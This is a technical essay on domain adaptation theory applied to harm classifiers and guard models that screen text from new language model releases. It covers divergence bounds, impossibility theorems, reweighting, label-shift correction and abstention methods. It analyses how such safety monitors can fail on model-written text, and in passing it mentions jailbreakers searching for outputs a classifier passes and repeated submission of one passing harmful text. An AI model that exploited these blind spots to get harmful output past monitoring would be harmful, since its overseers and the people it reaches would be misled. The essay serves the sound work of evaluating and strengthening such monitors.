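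A linear probe is more limited, and its hypothesis class may contain nothing equivalent to the two-feature detectors, in which case the table overstates the divergence. The right test is to train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to separate source from target. Because each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, the probe might separate them as well as the two-feature detectors do.

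Even if the bound of 0.76 is correct, the true error can be far lower, as the HateBench scores on model text suggest. The divergence includes any difference that classifiers in H can detect, such as punctuation or word frequency, even if it is unrelated to harm. If people and models use the same insults, a classifier that relies on those insults can work on both, even when a detector perfectly separates human text from model text.

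### Density ratios of whole texts

Some guarantees use the density ratio instead of the divergence. Importance weighting, for example, multiplies the error on each labelled source text by this ratio. For whole texts the ratio can be enormous, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and the logarithms therefore add up:

log [T(x) / S(x)] = Σᵢ log [T(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / S(xᵢ | earlier tokens)].

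If the average term is 0.1 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for texts from the target, a typical token is only about 10% more likely under the target than under the source. Over 200 tokens, however, the sum is 20 nats, so the whole text is about 485 million times more likely under the target. A bound that multiplies the source error by the largest density ratio would then be useless even if the source error were one in a million.

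The 0.1 is an illustration, but a common sampling setting can produce nearly as large a gap by itself. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, discards the rest, and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the kept tokens held an average of 92% of the probability on human passages. If the model's full distribution matches human writing, dividing by 0.92 at each step adds 0.083 nats per token, or about 17 nats over 200 tokens. The kept share may be higher on the model's own text, which would make the gap smaller.

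The detectors' results guarantee much less. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.95 implies a gap of at least 2.7 nats for a whole passage. The actual gap could be larger because the detectors used only two features of each text.

Discarding tokens also prevents the generator from producing some texts. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 excluded about 8% of the tokens that human writers had chosen, and keeping only the ten most likely tokens excluded about 18%. If each token had an independent 8% chance of being excluded, only one in 17 million human passages of 200 tokens would contain no excluded token. Exclusions probably aren't independent, but the generator is still likely to be unable to produce most human passages of that length.

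This favours transfer from human text to model text. A person could have written almost anything the generator produces, so the density ratio is finite, though it may be huge. When a classifier is trained only on model text and applied to human posts, however, most of the target texts have zero probability under the source, so no reweighting of source texts can represent them.

The missing tokens are often the informative ones. In a separate test on three GPT-2 models, keeping only the ten most likely tokens excluded 42% of the pieces of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of the pieces of function words. A classifier trained on text generated this way might rarely see unusual word choices, including new slang for a group of people.

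A deployer can also change the target distribution without changing the model. When Garcés Arias and colleagues switched Qwen2-7B from nucleus sampling to a rule that discards only tokens below a small fixed probability, the detector's AUROC fell by as much as 0.14. The same switch had mixed effects on detection of GPT2-XL text.

### Does a larger distance predict a larger loss?

A distance that gives no guarantee could still serve as a warning. In *Domain Divergences*, Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) tested 12 distance measures on about 130 source-target pairs. They fine-tuned a small language model on each source and correlated its drop in performance on the target with each measure.

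| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

If these are ordinary linear correlations, the proxy A-distance accounts for 18% to 29% of the variation in the losses. Comparing word frequencies, which requires no detector, worked about as well. The high figure for sentiment is less reliable than the others because it comes from only five domains, or about 20 pairs.

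*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covered seven language tasks and found a weaker relationship. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence and the drop from the source-domain score was 0.43 for sentiment, 0.02 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and −0.02 for question answering.

The difference in difficulty between the two domains predicted the drop in score much better. The researchers measured it by comparing the scores of models trained and tested within each domain. This difference correlated with the drop at 0.91 for the sentence task and 0.86 for question answering. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since the drop from the source score includes the difference in difficulty. But the finding fits the HateBench results, in which model text was far from the training data and still easier to classify. A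 deployer can't measure the difficulty of a new generator's text without labels.

### A bound for a single classifier

The HΔH-divergence allows for the worst pair of classifiers in H, but a deployer usually cares about one classifier, h. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derived a tighter bound for this case. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and another classifier h′ as

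Δ(h, h′) = Pr_T[h ≠ h′] − Pr_S[h ≠ h′].

Let y* be the function that gives every text its correct label, and suppose that it is the same for source and target. The error of h is its rate of disagreement with y*, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*).

This is exact, but nobody knows y* on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h as often as possible on the source and disagrees with it as often as possible on the target. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*. With n_S labelled source texts and n_T unlabelled target texts that the critic hasn't seen, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

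ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)].

The hats mark values measured on the samples. With a million texts from each side and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0027. The corresponding allowance in the basic bound was 1.38 for a linear probe on 4,096 numbers.

In the worked example from the previous section, the narrow classifier has a source error of 1%. The best critic is the broad classifier, which disagrees with it on 3% of the source and 7% of the target. Before allowing for sampling, the limit is 1% + (7% − 3%) = 5%. This equals the narrow classifier's true target error, while the basic bound gave 9%.

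The assumption about the critic replaces λ, but unlabelled text can't confirm it either. Suppose again that half of the target's "other harmless" texts are really harmful. None of the three classifiers flags those texts, so no critic can disagree with the narrow classifier about them. The limit stays at 5%, but the true error is 49%.

Allowing a larger set of critics makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound. If any function were allowed, the critic with the largest discrepancy would agree with h on texts that are more likely under the source and disagree with it on the rest. Its discrepancy would equal the largest gap that any detector can achieve, which for human and model text is again about 0.76 or more. Rosenfeld and Garg avoid this by allowing only critics that are linear functions of either the network's internal features or its raw output values.

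The bound was tested on 11 image datasets at 99% confidence. With critics that used the raw outputs, it held in 98.9% of cases, and predicted accuracy differed from true accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. With critics that used the internal features, it held in every case, but the average difference was 28 points. Four earlier methods that estimate accuracy from confidence scores came closer, at 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases.

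The raw-output version held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make source and target look alike. That training hides the differences the critic depends on.

### The test on toxic comments

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried Rosenfeld and Garg's method on text for the first time. Their source data were Civil Comments posts without the dataset's "black" identity label, and their target data were posts with that label. Half of each set was toxic. A linear classifier labeled about 75% of the source posts and 65% of the target posts correctly. The method gave a lower bound of about 58% on target accuracy, which was correct and above the 50% expected from guessing.

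Mishra and Liu's version raised the limit to about 63%. It assumes that the classifier does no worse on target texts that a detector mistakes for source texts than on similar source texts, so it gives less weight to the critic's disagreement on those target texts. The tighter limits were less reliable. For critics that used raw outputs, they held in 93.4% of cases across the image datasets, down from 98.9%. The change would probably help less with human and model text, because a good detector rarely confuses the two.

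With half of the posts toxic, a classifier could meet the limits of 58% and 63% and still miss 84% and 74% of the toxic posts, respectively. People wrote both sets of comments, so this single test shows that the method can work for toxicity, but not that it works when a language model writes the text.

### Later tests and a newer theorem

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, repeated the image experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. They proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's training objective can favour the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, which makes the discrepancy too small, so the limit looks tighter than it should. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, such as harmful and harmless. But the limits also failed more often than they should at high confidence levels, even with a corrected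 objective.

Marchant and colleagues then altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the limit and the true error. They concluded that the assumptions behind such bounds may not always hold in practice. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by pointing out that nobody chooses the target data and its correct labels to make h fail. But people who write jailbreaks search for harmful outputs that a classifier will pass, so the assumption is harder to defend for a safety classifier.

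Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened the theory in another way. For a fixed classifier h, define

M(h) = max over f in H of (Pr_T[h ≠ f] − ε_S(f)).

M(h) can be estimated from labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and the target error is at most M(h) + λ. This follows from setting f to h*, the classifier with the smallest joint error. The target error of h is at most Pr_T[h ≠ h*] + ε_T(h*), which equals Pr_T[h ≠ h*] − ε_S(h*) + λ.

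In the worked example, M is 5% for the narrow classifier, so the limit is still 9%. Training h specifically to make a quantity like M small on the source improves the limit. Stavropoulos shows that this removes the lowest source error in H from the limit, apart from a small training error. For a good safety classifier, that lowers the limit by perhaps a few percentage points, but the distance between human and model text still adds about 76 points, and the limit still includes λ.

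### Are successive models closer to each other?

A company could use labelled text from its previous generator as the source instead of human comments. This would help if successive versions of a model write more like each other than like people. Results from Garcés Arias and colleagues offer some indirect support. A detector trained only on human text and the output of GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, had an average AUROC of 0.949 on text from five newer models. Detectors trained on each newer model's own text averaged 0.950.

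So these models differ from people in similar ways, at least in predictability and variety. They could still differ from each other in vocabulary, formatting or what they refuse to write. None of these detectors was used to distinguish one model's text from another's, as the bound requires. The ExpGuard test with two Mistral models also suggests that a change of generator can affect a guard model.

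A company could test this directly by running the same prompts through both versions, training a detector to tell the outputs apart, and measuring its error rate, e. The versions would have to be almost indistinguishable for the basic bound to be useful. If the detector is wrong 40% of the time, half the distance is still 0.20. It falls to 0.02 only when the detector is wrong 49% of the time.

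## What is impossible without labels from the new model?

Comparing the outputs of two generators shows how much the text has changed, but not which of the new texts are harmful. If the new generator writes texts unlike anything in the labelled data, no method can work out their labels from unlabelled text alone, however much of it there is. A guarantee then requires either an assumption about the missing labels or labelling some of the new texts.

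### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a company has a large set of labelled comments and a large set of unlabelled outputs from a new generator. The generator writes 2% of its outputs in a form that never occurs in the comments. The classifier is always right about the other 98%, and 1% of those are harmful.

Every text in the new form is harmful in world A and harmless in world B. The labelled comments are the same in both worlds, because none of them has the new form. The unlabelled outputs are also the same, because only their correct labels differ. A training method therefore receives the same data in both worlds and produces the same classifier.

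Let q be the share of new-form texts that this classifier flags. Its average error is 2% × (1 − q) in world A and 2% × q in world B. These add up to 2%, so at least one of them is 1% or more. Guessing at random makes the two errors equal but doesn't reduce their sum.

The miss rate can be far higher than that.

| What the classifier does with the new form | Miss rate in world A | False-positive rate in world B |
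|---|---|---|
| Passes all of it | 67% | 0% |
| Flags half of it | 34% | 1.0% |
| Flags all of it | 0% | 2.0% |

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 outputs have the new form, and 980 of the other 98,000 are harmful. In world A, where the new form is always harmful, a classifier that passes every output in that form misses 2,000 of the 2,980 harmful texts. A classifier that cautiously flags all 2,000 avoids this, but in world B, where the new form is always harmless, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. If the generator wrote only in the new form, the average error would be at least 50% in one of the worlds.

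Assuming covariate shift doesn't help the company choose, because the assumption holds in both worlds. The new-form texts never had labels in the source, so no text's label has changed.

### The 2010 theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turns this argument into two theorems about every possible training method. It defines a learner as any rule that takes m labelled source texts and n unlabelled target texts and returns a classifier, which doesn't have to belong to H.

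The theorem on small joint error applies if, on some set of texts, H contains more than two different classifiers and the sets of texts they flag are nested inside one another. Thresholds on a score meet this condition. The theorem reads as follows:

For every ε > 0 there exist a labelled source S and an unlabelled target T such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, there exists a labelling f of the texts for which

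- λ ≤ ε,
- covariate shift holds, and
- with probability at least ½ over the samples, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least ½.

The theorem on small divergence has the same form, with d_HΔH(S, T) ≤ ε in place of λ ≤ ε. It applies whenever H has finite VC dimension and there are infinitely many possible texts.

The theorems rule out a single learner that succeeds for every labelling that fits the assumptions, although for any one labelling some learner will succeed, if only by a lucky guess. The two distributions are fixed before anyone chooses the learner or the sample sizes, so collecting more data of the same kind can't help. The labelling is chosen last and may depend on the learner.

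In one example where the joint error is small, a number between 0 and 1 represents each text, and H contains the classifiers that flag everything above some threshold. The example reverses the paper's labels so that harm is rare. Source texts are spread evenly over the range. Those between 0.97 and 0.99 are harmful, and the rest are harmless. All target texts lie above 0.99, in the gaps between source texts, so no text occurs in both distributions.

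In world A, all target texts are harmful. A threshold of 0.97 classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies only 1% of the source, so λ is 1%. In world B, all target texts are harmless. A classifier that flags nothing is correct on all of them and misses the harmful 2% of the source, so λ is 2%. H contains a good classifier for either world, but the learner can't distinguish the two worlds. On any given sample, the learner's target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. So in at least one of the worlds, the error is ½ or more with probability at least ½.

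The same example shows why reweighting isn't a safe remedy. Ordinary training picks the threshold of 0.97, which has the lowest source error. The resulting classifier is right about every target text in world A and wrong about every one in world B. Reweighting the source to resemble the target puts nearly all the weight on source texts above 0.99. These are harmless, so the reweighted classifier flags nothing and is right about every target text in world B but wrong about every one in world A. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that reweighting can fix a failing classifier or break a working one when the training data look the same.

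A row of 2,000 texts illustrates the theorem on small divergence. The odd-numbered texts, all harmless, are the source, and the even-numbered texts are the target. Two threshold classifiers disagree on a stretch of the row. The share of the source in any stretch differs from the share of the target by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a longer row can make this difference arbitrarily small.

If the even texts are all harmless, flagging nothing is always right and λ is 0. If they are all harmful, the source and target error rates add up to about 1 for every threshold, so λ is close to 1. For example, a threshold that flags the top 30% of the row is wrong about 30% of the source and 70% of the target. There is no way to tell from the data that λ is this high.

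| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, by the basic bound |

A small divergence and a small λ are enough together without covariate shift, which Ben-David and colleagues therefore call "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. The divergence between human and model text probably isn't small, so a company that moves a classifier from one to the other can at best assume covariate shift and a small λ, and those two assumptions aren't enough.

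### When the source covers every text

In these examples, some target texts have zero probability under the source. That may not be true of real human text, because a person could have written almost anything a generator produces. In that case, a learner given enough labelled comments would see every possible text. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that this takes a discouragingly large amount of data, even under very favourable conditions.

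They assume covariate shift and a density ratio of at most 2, so every text is at least half as likely under the source as under the target. H contains only "flag everything" and "flag nothing", which makes the divergence zero, and one of the two is right about every target text. A single label from the target would show which. Without one, suppose there are N possible texts and the learner must achieve a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below ½. No learner can do this in every such case if

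m + n < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) N].

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source is spread evenly over all N texts, half of them harmful, and the target is spread evenly over either the harmful half or the harmless half. The learner can tell which half only if a text appears in both samples, because otherwise it doesn't know the label of any target text. With a trillion possible texts and half a million drawn from each of the source and the target, the expected number of matches is only 0.25. If both ε and δ are 10%, the learner needs at least about 775,000 texts in total, according to the formula.

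A trillion is far too low for real text. If a writer had just two choices at each of 200 tokens, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible texts, and the learner would need about 10³⁰ samples.

This calculation treats every text as unrelated to every other, which is unrealistic. A further lower bound of Ben-David and Urner's, which Redko and colleagues reproduce, assumes that similar texts have the same label. Each text is a point in a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1, and texts with different labels are at least 1/L apart, for some L above 1. The learner then needs

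m + n ≥ √[(L + 1)^d (1 − 2(ε + δ))].

With L = 2 and the same ε and δ, the formula gives about 190 texts in 10 dimensions and about 6 × 10²³ in 100 dimensions. A guard model's hidden state can have 4,096 dimensions, though real texts may vary along far fewer. The assumption that similar texts share a label therefore helps only if the representation is simple enough or the labels follow a more regular pattern than the formula assumes.

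Knowledge about the source is more useful here than knowledge about the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that if a small known class contains a classifier that is always right on the source, ordinary training can find a nearly perfect source classifier. Its target error is at most its source error times the largest density ratio. In the case above, neither classifier in H has a source error below 50%, so λ is ½ and this approach doesn't work.

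Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, concludes from these results that reweighting generally requires unrealistically large samples. But Ben-David and Urner describe settings where unlabelled outputs from the new model can make up most of the large sample, so only a modest number of labelled source texts is needed.

Unlabelled text can also show which mistakes matter. Redko and colleagues describe a case that is easy to adapt to a linear probe. Suppose three kinds of text lie on a straight line in the hidden space, with a harmless kind in the middle and a harmful kind at each end. A linear probe that doesn't flag the middle can flag only one of the ends. If the new generator writes only the harmless kind and one of the harmful kinds, its unlabelled outputs show which end the probe should flag. Without them, the company has to guess, and a wrong guess misses all the harmful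 text. The unlabelled outputs help here because the labelled source data already covers all three kinds.

Even when the source and target distributions are identical, unlabelled text has limited value. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, 2008) found that, roughly speaking, it can't reduce the number of labelled examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy without very strong assumptions about how the labels relate to the texts.

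### Why making the texts look alike doesn't help

Training methods that make a model represent source and target texts similarly use labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, so the 2010 theorems apply to them unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that such methods have succeeded in various applications but have also failed on closely related tasks, such as moving from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

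The earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, with two ranges of numbers, showed that source and target features can match perfectly while a classifier labels every source input correctly and every target input incorrectly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) contains a similar example.

A difference in harm rates is enough to cause such a failure. Suppose that half of the training texts are harmful, as in many balanced datasets, but only 1% of the new generator's texts are. If the features match perfectly, any classifier that uses them flags the same share r of both. A classifier that flags a share r of texts when the harm rate is π must be wrong about at least |r − π| of them. So

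ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.01| ≥ 0.49.

If the classifier makes no errors on the source, it flags half of the target, including at least 49.5% of the harmless texts. If it flags only 1% of the target, it misses at least 98% of the harmful source texts. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on error when the features match but the harm rates differ, and they suggest matching the harm rates as well. To do that, a company has to know the new generator's harm rate, which again requires labels or an assumption.

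A company would probably notice if its classifier flagged half of all outputs. The failure is harder to see when the source and target have the same harm rate. Suppose that 1% of texts are harmful in each, and the training method matches the harmful source texts with a harmless 1% of the target. A classifier that is perfect on the source then flags those harmless target texts and misses every harmful one. Its flag rate on the target is 1%, as expected, and its average error there is only 2%.

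### Estimating accuracy is just as hard

Without assumptions, a company also cannot determine how well its existing classifier works on the new text, even if it has no plans to retrain. In the first example, a classifier that passes the new form has an average error of 2% in world A and 0% in world B. The data are the same in both worlds, so the company cannot tell which error rate is correct.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this in general. Perfect knowledge of the source distribution, including its labels, and of the exact frequency of every target text is enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if it also determines the probability that each target text is harmful. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier.

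Suppose two different sets of labels for the new model's outputs both fit the available data. A classifier that flags exactly the texts more likely to be harmful under the first set than under the second has a different accuracy under each. A formula that uses only the available data gives the same estimate in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

Garg and colleagues also give an example in which the distribution changed by either covariate shift or label shift, and nobody knows which. A simpler version uses only the tone of each text. Of 1,000 source texts, 500 are harmful (400 heated, 100 calm) and 500 are harmless (50 heated, 450 calm). The classifier flags every heated text. The new generator produces only 170 heated texts in every 1,000.

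Under label shift, harmful and harmless texts each keep their old mix of tones, so the harm rate must have fallen from 50% to 10%. Under covariate shift, the probability of harm for a given tone stays the same, so about 30% of the outputs are harmful.

| Out of 1,000 new texts | Harmful | Missed | Miss rate | Harmless texts flagged | False-positive rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
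| Label shift | 100 | 20 | 20% | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| Covariate shift | 302 | 151 | 50% | 19 | 3% | 17% |

The classifier flags 170 texts under either assumption. No method gives the right answer under both, and the miss rates differ much more than the average errors do. More unlabelled text would only confirm that 17% of outputs are heated.

Garg and colleagues also propose an estimator, which predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods in their tests. They acknowledge that, by their theorem, it must fail on some shifts.

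### Are these only worst cases?

The labels in these proofs are much stranger than those of real texts. In the row of odd and even texts, for example, each harmful text can sit between two harmless ones. Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They wanted assumptions that an expert in the field could judge, that have a precise mathematical form, and that are strong enough to give a guarantee. They thought very few of the assumptions in use met these requirements.

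Real text has some of the regularity that the proofs leave out. In the rewriting test by Eiras and colleagues, for example, changing an answer's style almost never changed its correct label. If a new generator changes only the style of its texts, the correct labels should mostly carry over from older texts with the same content, which would rule out one of the two worlds.

But small changes can also reverse a label. Adding "police arrested a man who had written" before a threat turns it into news reporting. Stable labels don't help if the classifier fails to recognise the content in its new style. In the same test, the HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful answers when they were retold as stories.

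Pretraining is a stronger reason for optimism. A guard model starts from a language model trained on far more text than the labelled set. That text probably includes writing like the new generator's and discussions of why such writing is harmful. The guard model's features may therefore place a new kind of threat near familiar ones, even if no labelled example looks like it. An LLM judge may not need labelled source texts at all.

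The theorems still apply to pretrained classifiers. They cover learners that are any function of the data, including those with a language model built in, and the labelling on which such a learner fails may contradict what the language model learned. In practice, pretraining helps to the extent that the correct labels agree with what the model learned from it. That is often plausible, but it depends on the policy and the texts. HateRoBERTa is built on a pretrained language model, yet it missed far more of the model-written arguments than of the hateful human posts behind them.

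*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) defines a quantity that expresses what has to be true for a source classifier to carry over. With ε as the allowed source error, it is

δ(ε) = the largest target error of any classifier in H with a source error of at most ε.

(This δ is not the failure probability above.) If δ(ε) is small, every classifier that does well on the source also does well on the target, so it doesn't matter which one training produces. In the earlier example with the narrow, broad and keyword classifiers, δ(2%) is 5% and δ(3%) is 7%. In the first example of this section, if H can flag or pass the new form freely, δ(0) is 2% in either world. Pretraining might lower δ(ε) by making training unlikely to produce classifiers that do well only on the source, which in effect shrinks H. But δ(ε) depends on the target labels.

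No amount of source labels and unlabelled outputs can confirm an assumption that decides between world A and world B, because those data look the same in both. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) makes the same point about guarantees under covariate shift, which also require either overlap between source and target or a known mathematical form for the labelling rule. Success on earlier generators is evidence for the assumption. It makes world A less likely for the next generator but can't exclude it.

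A company can instead work with degrees of belief. If past experience makes it 90% sure that the new-form texts are all harmless, passing them gives an expected error of 10% on those texts, and no other choice does better. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops this idea. It measures how uncertain the target labels remain given all the available data, and proves that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error. The limit depends on the degrees of belief assumed, and the average error over possible worlds can be low even when one of them is very bad. In the first example, the company's expected average error is only 0.2%, but there is still a one in ten chance that its classifier misses 67% of the harmful texts. Because the two worlds disagree about every new-form text, one correct label on any of those texts would show which world is the real one.

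## Which extra assumptions bring a guarantee back?

A company with no labeled outputs from the new generator can still get a guarantee if it assumes something stayed the same or lets the classifier decline to answer. These methods work on simple data, but on whole texts most need very large samples or an assumption that a new model release could easily break.

### Reweighting the old labels

If only the frequencies of texts have changed, the old labelled texts can stand in for the new ones, as long as each counts in proportion to how much more common it has become. Importance weighting gives each labelled source text x the weight w(x) = T(x)/S(x), which is its density ratio. Let L(x) be 1 if a classifier h mislabels x and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted source error then equals the target error on average:

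E_S[w(x) L(x)] = Σ S(x) · [T(x)/S(x)] · L(x) = Σ T(x) L(x) = ε_T(h).

This requires covariate shift, because L(x) has to be the same under the source and target distributions. It also requires every text that can occur under the target to have nonzero probability under the source.

In the earlier example with the narrow classifier, polite harmful texts rose from 1% of the source to 5% of the target, so each gets a weight of 5. They are the classifier's only errors, so its target error is 1% × 5 = 5%. The same weights also give the miss rate, which is an advantage over the domain adaptation bounds, since those limit only the average error. Blunt harmful texts fell from 9% to 5%, so after weighting, polite and blunt texts each make up half of the harmful texts, and the classifier misses 50% of harmful texts.

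The weakness is variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the weights average 1 and have a variance of d₂ − 1, where

d₂ = Σ T(x)² / S(x).

Let M be the largest weight, n the number of labelled source texts and ε̂_w(h) the weighted error on them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_w(h) + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √[2 d₂ log(1/δ) / n].

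In the example, d₂ is about 1.18 and M is 5. With 10,000 labelled texts and 95% confidence, the last two terms add 2.8 percentage points, which is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

The result is much less favourable for whole texts. If the average log ratio is 20 nats, as in the earlier illustration with 200 tokens, d₂ is at least 485 million, and the company would need more than a trillion labelled texts to bring the square root down to five percentage points. A sharper proof wouldn't remove the problem, because Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For large enough samples, if H contains a classifier that is always wrong, there is a small fixed probability that the weighted estimate for some classifier in H is off by at least √[(d₂ − 1)/(4n)].

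They illustrate the problem with bell curves. If the target is ten times as spread out as the source, a source sample contains very few points far from the centre, and those few get nearly all the weight. They also ran a two-dimensional experiment, training classifiers on source clusters that were narrower than the target clusters. When the source clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, the weighted method learned quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. The variance of the weights is finite only if the source clusters are more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target clusters.

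Practitioners often cap the largest weights. This reduces the variance but biases the estimate, and in the same experiment capping the top 1% of weights made the results worse. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better. All these results assume that the weights are known, but a company would have to estimate them.

A company could keep the weights small by computing them from a summary of each text, such as its topic or tone. It would then have to assume that texts with a given topic or tone are as likely to be harmful as they were in the training data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a medical example of this kind of assumption failing: a cough can be stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in normal times. Similarly, a polite tone might reveal much more about harm in a jailbroken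 model's outputs than in human comments.

### Correcting for a changed harm rate

Label shift assumes that only the harm rate has changed. Under that assumption, the classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate are the same as on the source data, which provides the guarantee about missed harm that the average-error bounds lack. The new harm rate is unknown, but the company can work it out from the share of texts that the classifier flags.

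If the miss rate is m, the false-positive rate is f and the classifier flags a share r of the new texts, then r = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f. Solving for the harm rate π gives

π = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of labels by using the confusion matrix, which records how often each combination of verdict and correct label occurs. Suppose 10% of the source texts were harmful and the classifier has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

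| Verdict | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Share of new texts with this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5% | 0.9% | 1.94% |
| Passed | 0.5% | 89.1% | 98.06% |

Let a be the factor by which harmful texts have become more common, and b the factor for harmless texts. The two rows give two equations:

9.5a + 0.9b = 1.94
0.5a + 89.1b = 98.06.

The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 1.1, so the harm rate has fallen from 10% to 1%. The company can use these factors to correct the classifier's scores. A calibrated score of 0.9 used to mean odds of 9 to 1 that a text was harmful. Multiplying those odds by a/b = 1/11 gives 9 to 11, or a 45% probability.

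When harm is rare, the estimate needs a precise measurement of the false-positive rate. With 10,000 harmless test texts and a false-positive rate of 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.1 percentage points. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, this error alone is as large as the rate the company wants to estimate.

The error bound that Lipton and colleagues proved also gets weaker when one label is rare in the source data. Even for a perfect classifier, it requires more than about 1.7 billion labelled texts if 0.1% are harmful, but only about 2,500 if half are. These sample sizes are sufficient for the proof and probably larger than necessary in practice, but the difference between them is a reason to use a balanced test set, which the label-shift assumption allows.

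The method fails when the harmful texts themselves change. In the earlier example, a flag rate of 1.09% could mean either that the harm rate had fallen to 0.1% or that the classifier now missed 90% of harmful texts. The formula always gives the first answer, so the company could conclude that harm had fallen tenfold when the classifier was instead missing most harmful texts.

A change in the harmless texts also makes the formula inaccurate, as the HateBench data show. Perspective flagged 67% of GPT-4's samples. With Perspective's error rates on GPT-3.5's text, the formula estimates that 65% of GPT-4's samples were hateful, but human annotators labeled 31% hateful. The estimate is too high because Perspective's false-positive rate rose from 18% on GPT-3.5's text to 54% on GPT-4's.

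Giving blunt and polite harmful texts separate labels lets the method allow for changes in their proportions, but only if the classifier's verdicts distinguish the labels. The narrow classifier passes polite harmful texts and harmless texts alike, so their columns in its confusion matrix are proportional and the equations have no unique solution. The method therefore can't count the harmful texts that the classifier always misses.

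*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with two others. One adds a penalty that keeps the estimated factors close to 1, and the other uses the classifier's scores to find the harm rate that makes the new data most likely. Both still assume that harmful and harmless texts haven't changed, which is plausible if the same generator gets a different mix of users. The assumption is much less plausible for a new generator, because it changes how both kinds of text are written.

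### Letting the classifier decline individual texts

In the example with worlds A and B, the new generator wrote 2% of its outputs in a form that never occurred in the source, and no method could tell whether those texts were harmful. A classifier that may abstain doesn't have to guess about them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for classification with abstention that holds for any target distribution, including one that an attacker chooses.

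In their setting, known as PQ learning, the learner receives labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts. It returns a classifier h and a rule for which texts to accept. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

- It accepts and mislabels at most a small share of target texts.
- It rejects at most a small share of source texts.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled source texts.
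2. Search H for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every source text in the sample but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target texts, counting only those that the rule still accepts.
3. If there is such a rival, reject every text on which it disagrees with h, and search again. If there isn't, stop.

The proof assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in H and that this rule is the same for source and target. Because h makes no errors on the source sample, it agrees with the correct rule there, so the correct rule is a possible rival. If accepted texts that h labels wrongly made up more than a share ε of the target texts, the search would have found a rival and continued. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the target sample, so the search ends after at most 1/ε rounds.

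With ε at 1%, Rejectron would find a rival that disagrees with h about the new form and would reject every text in that form. Out of 100,000 outputs, 2,000 would get no verdict, and the classifier would classify the other 98,000 correctly in both worlds. The rival resembles Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, but here it determines which texts to reject instead of how large the error might be.

Rejectron can also defend against a simple attack in which someone finds one harmful text that the classifier passes and submits it thousands of times. A rule fixed in advance can't guard against this, because the text may look ordinary. Rejectron can detect that a suspicious number of target texts lie where h and a rival classifier disagree, but it needs a batch of target texts first. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check daily and sending the rejected items for inspection.

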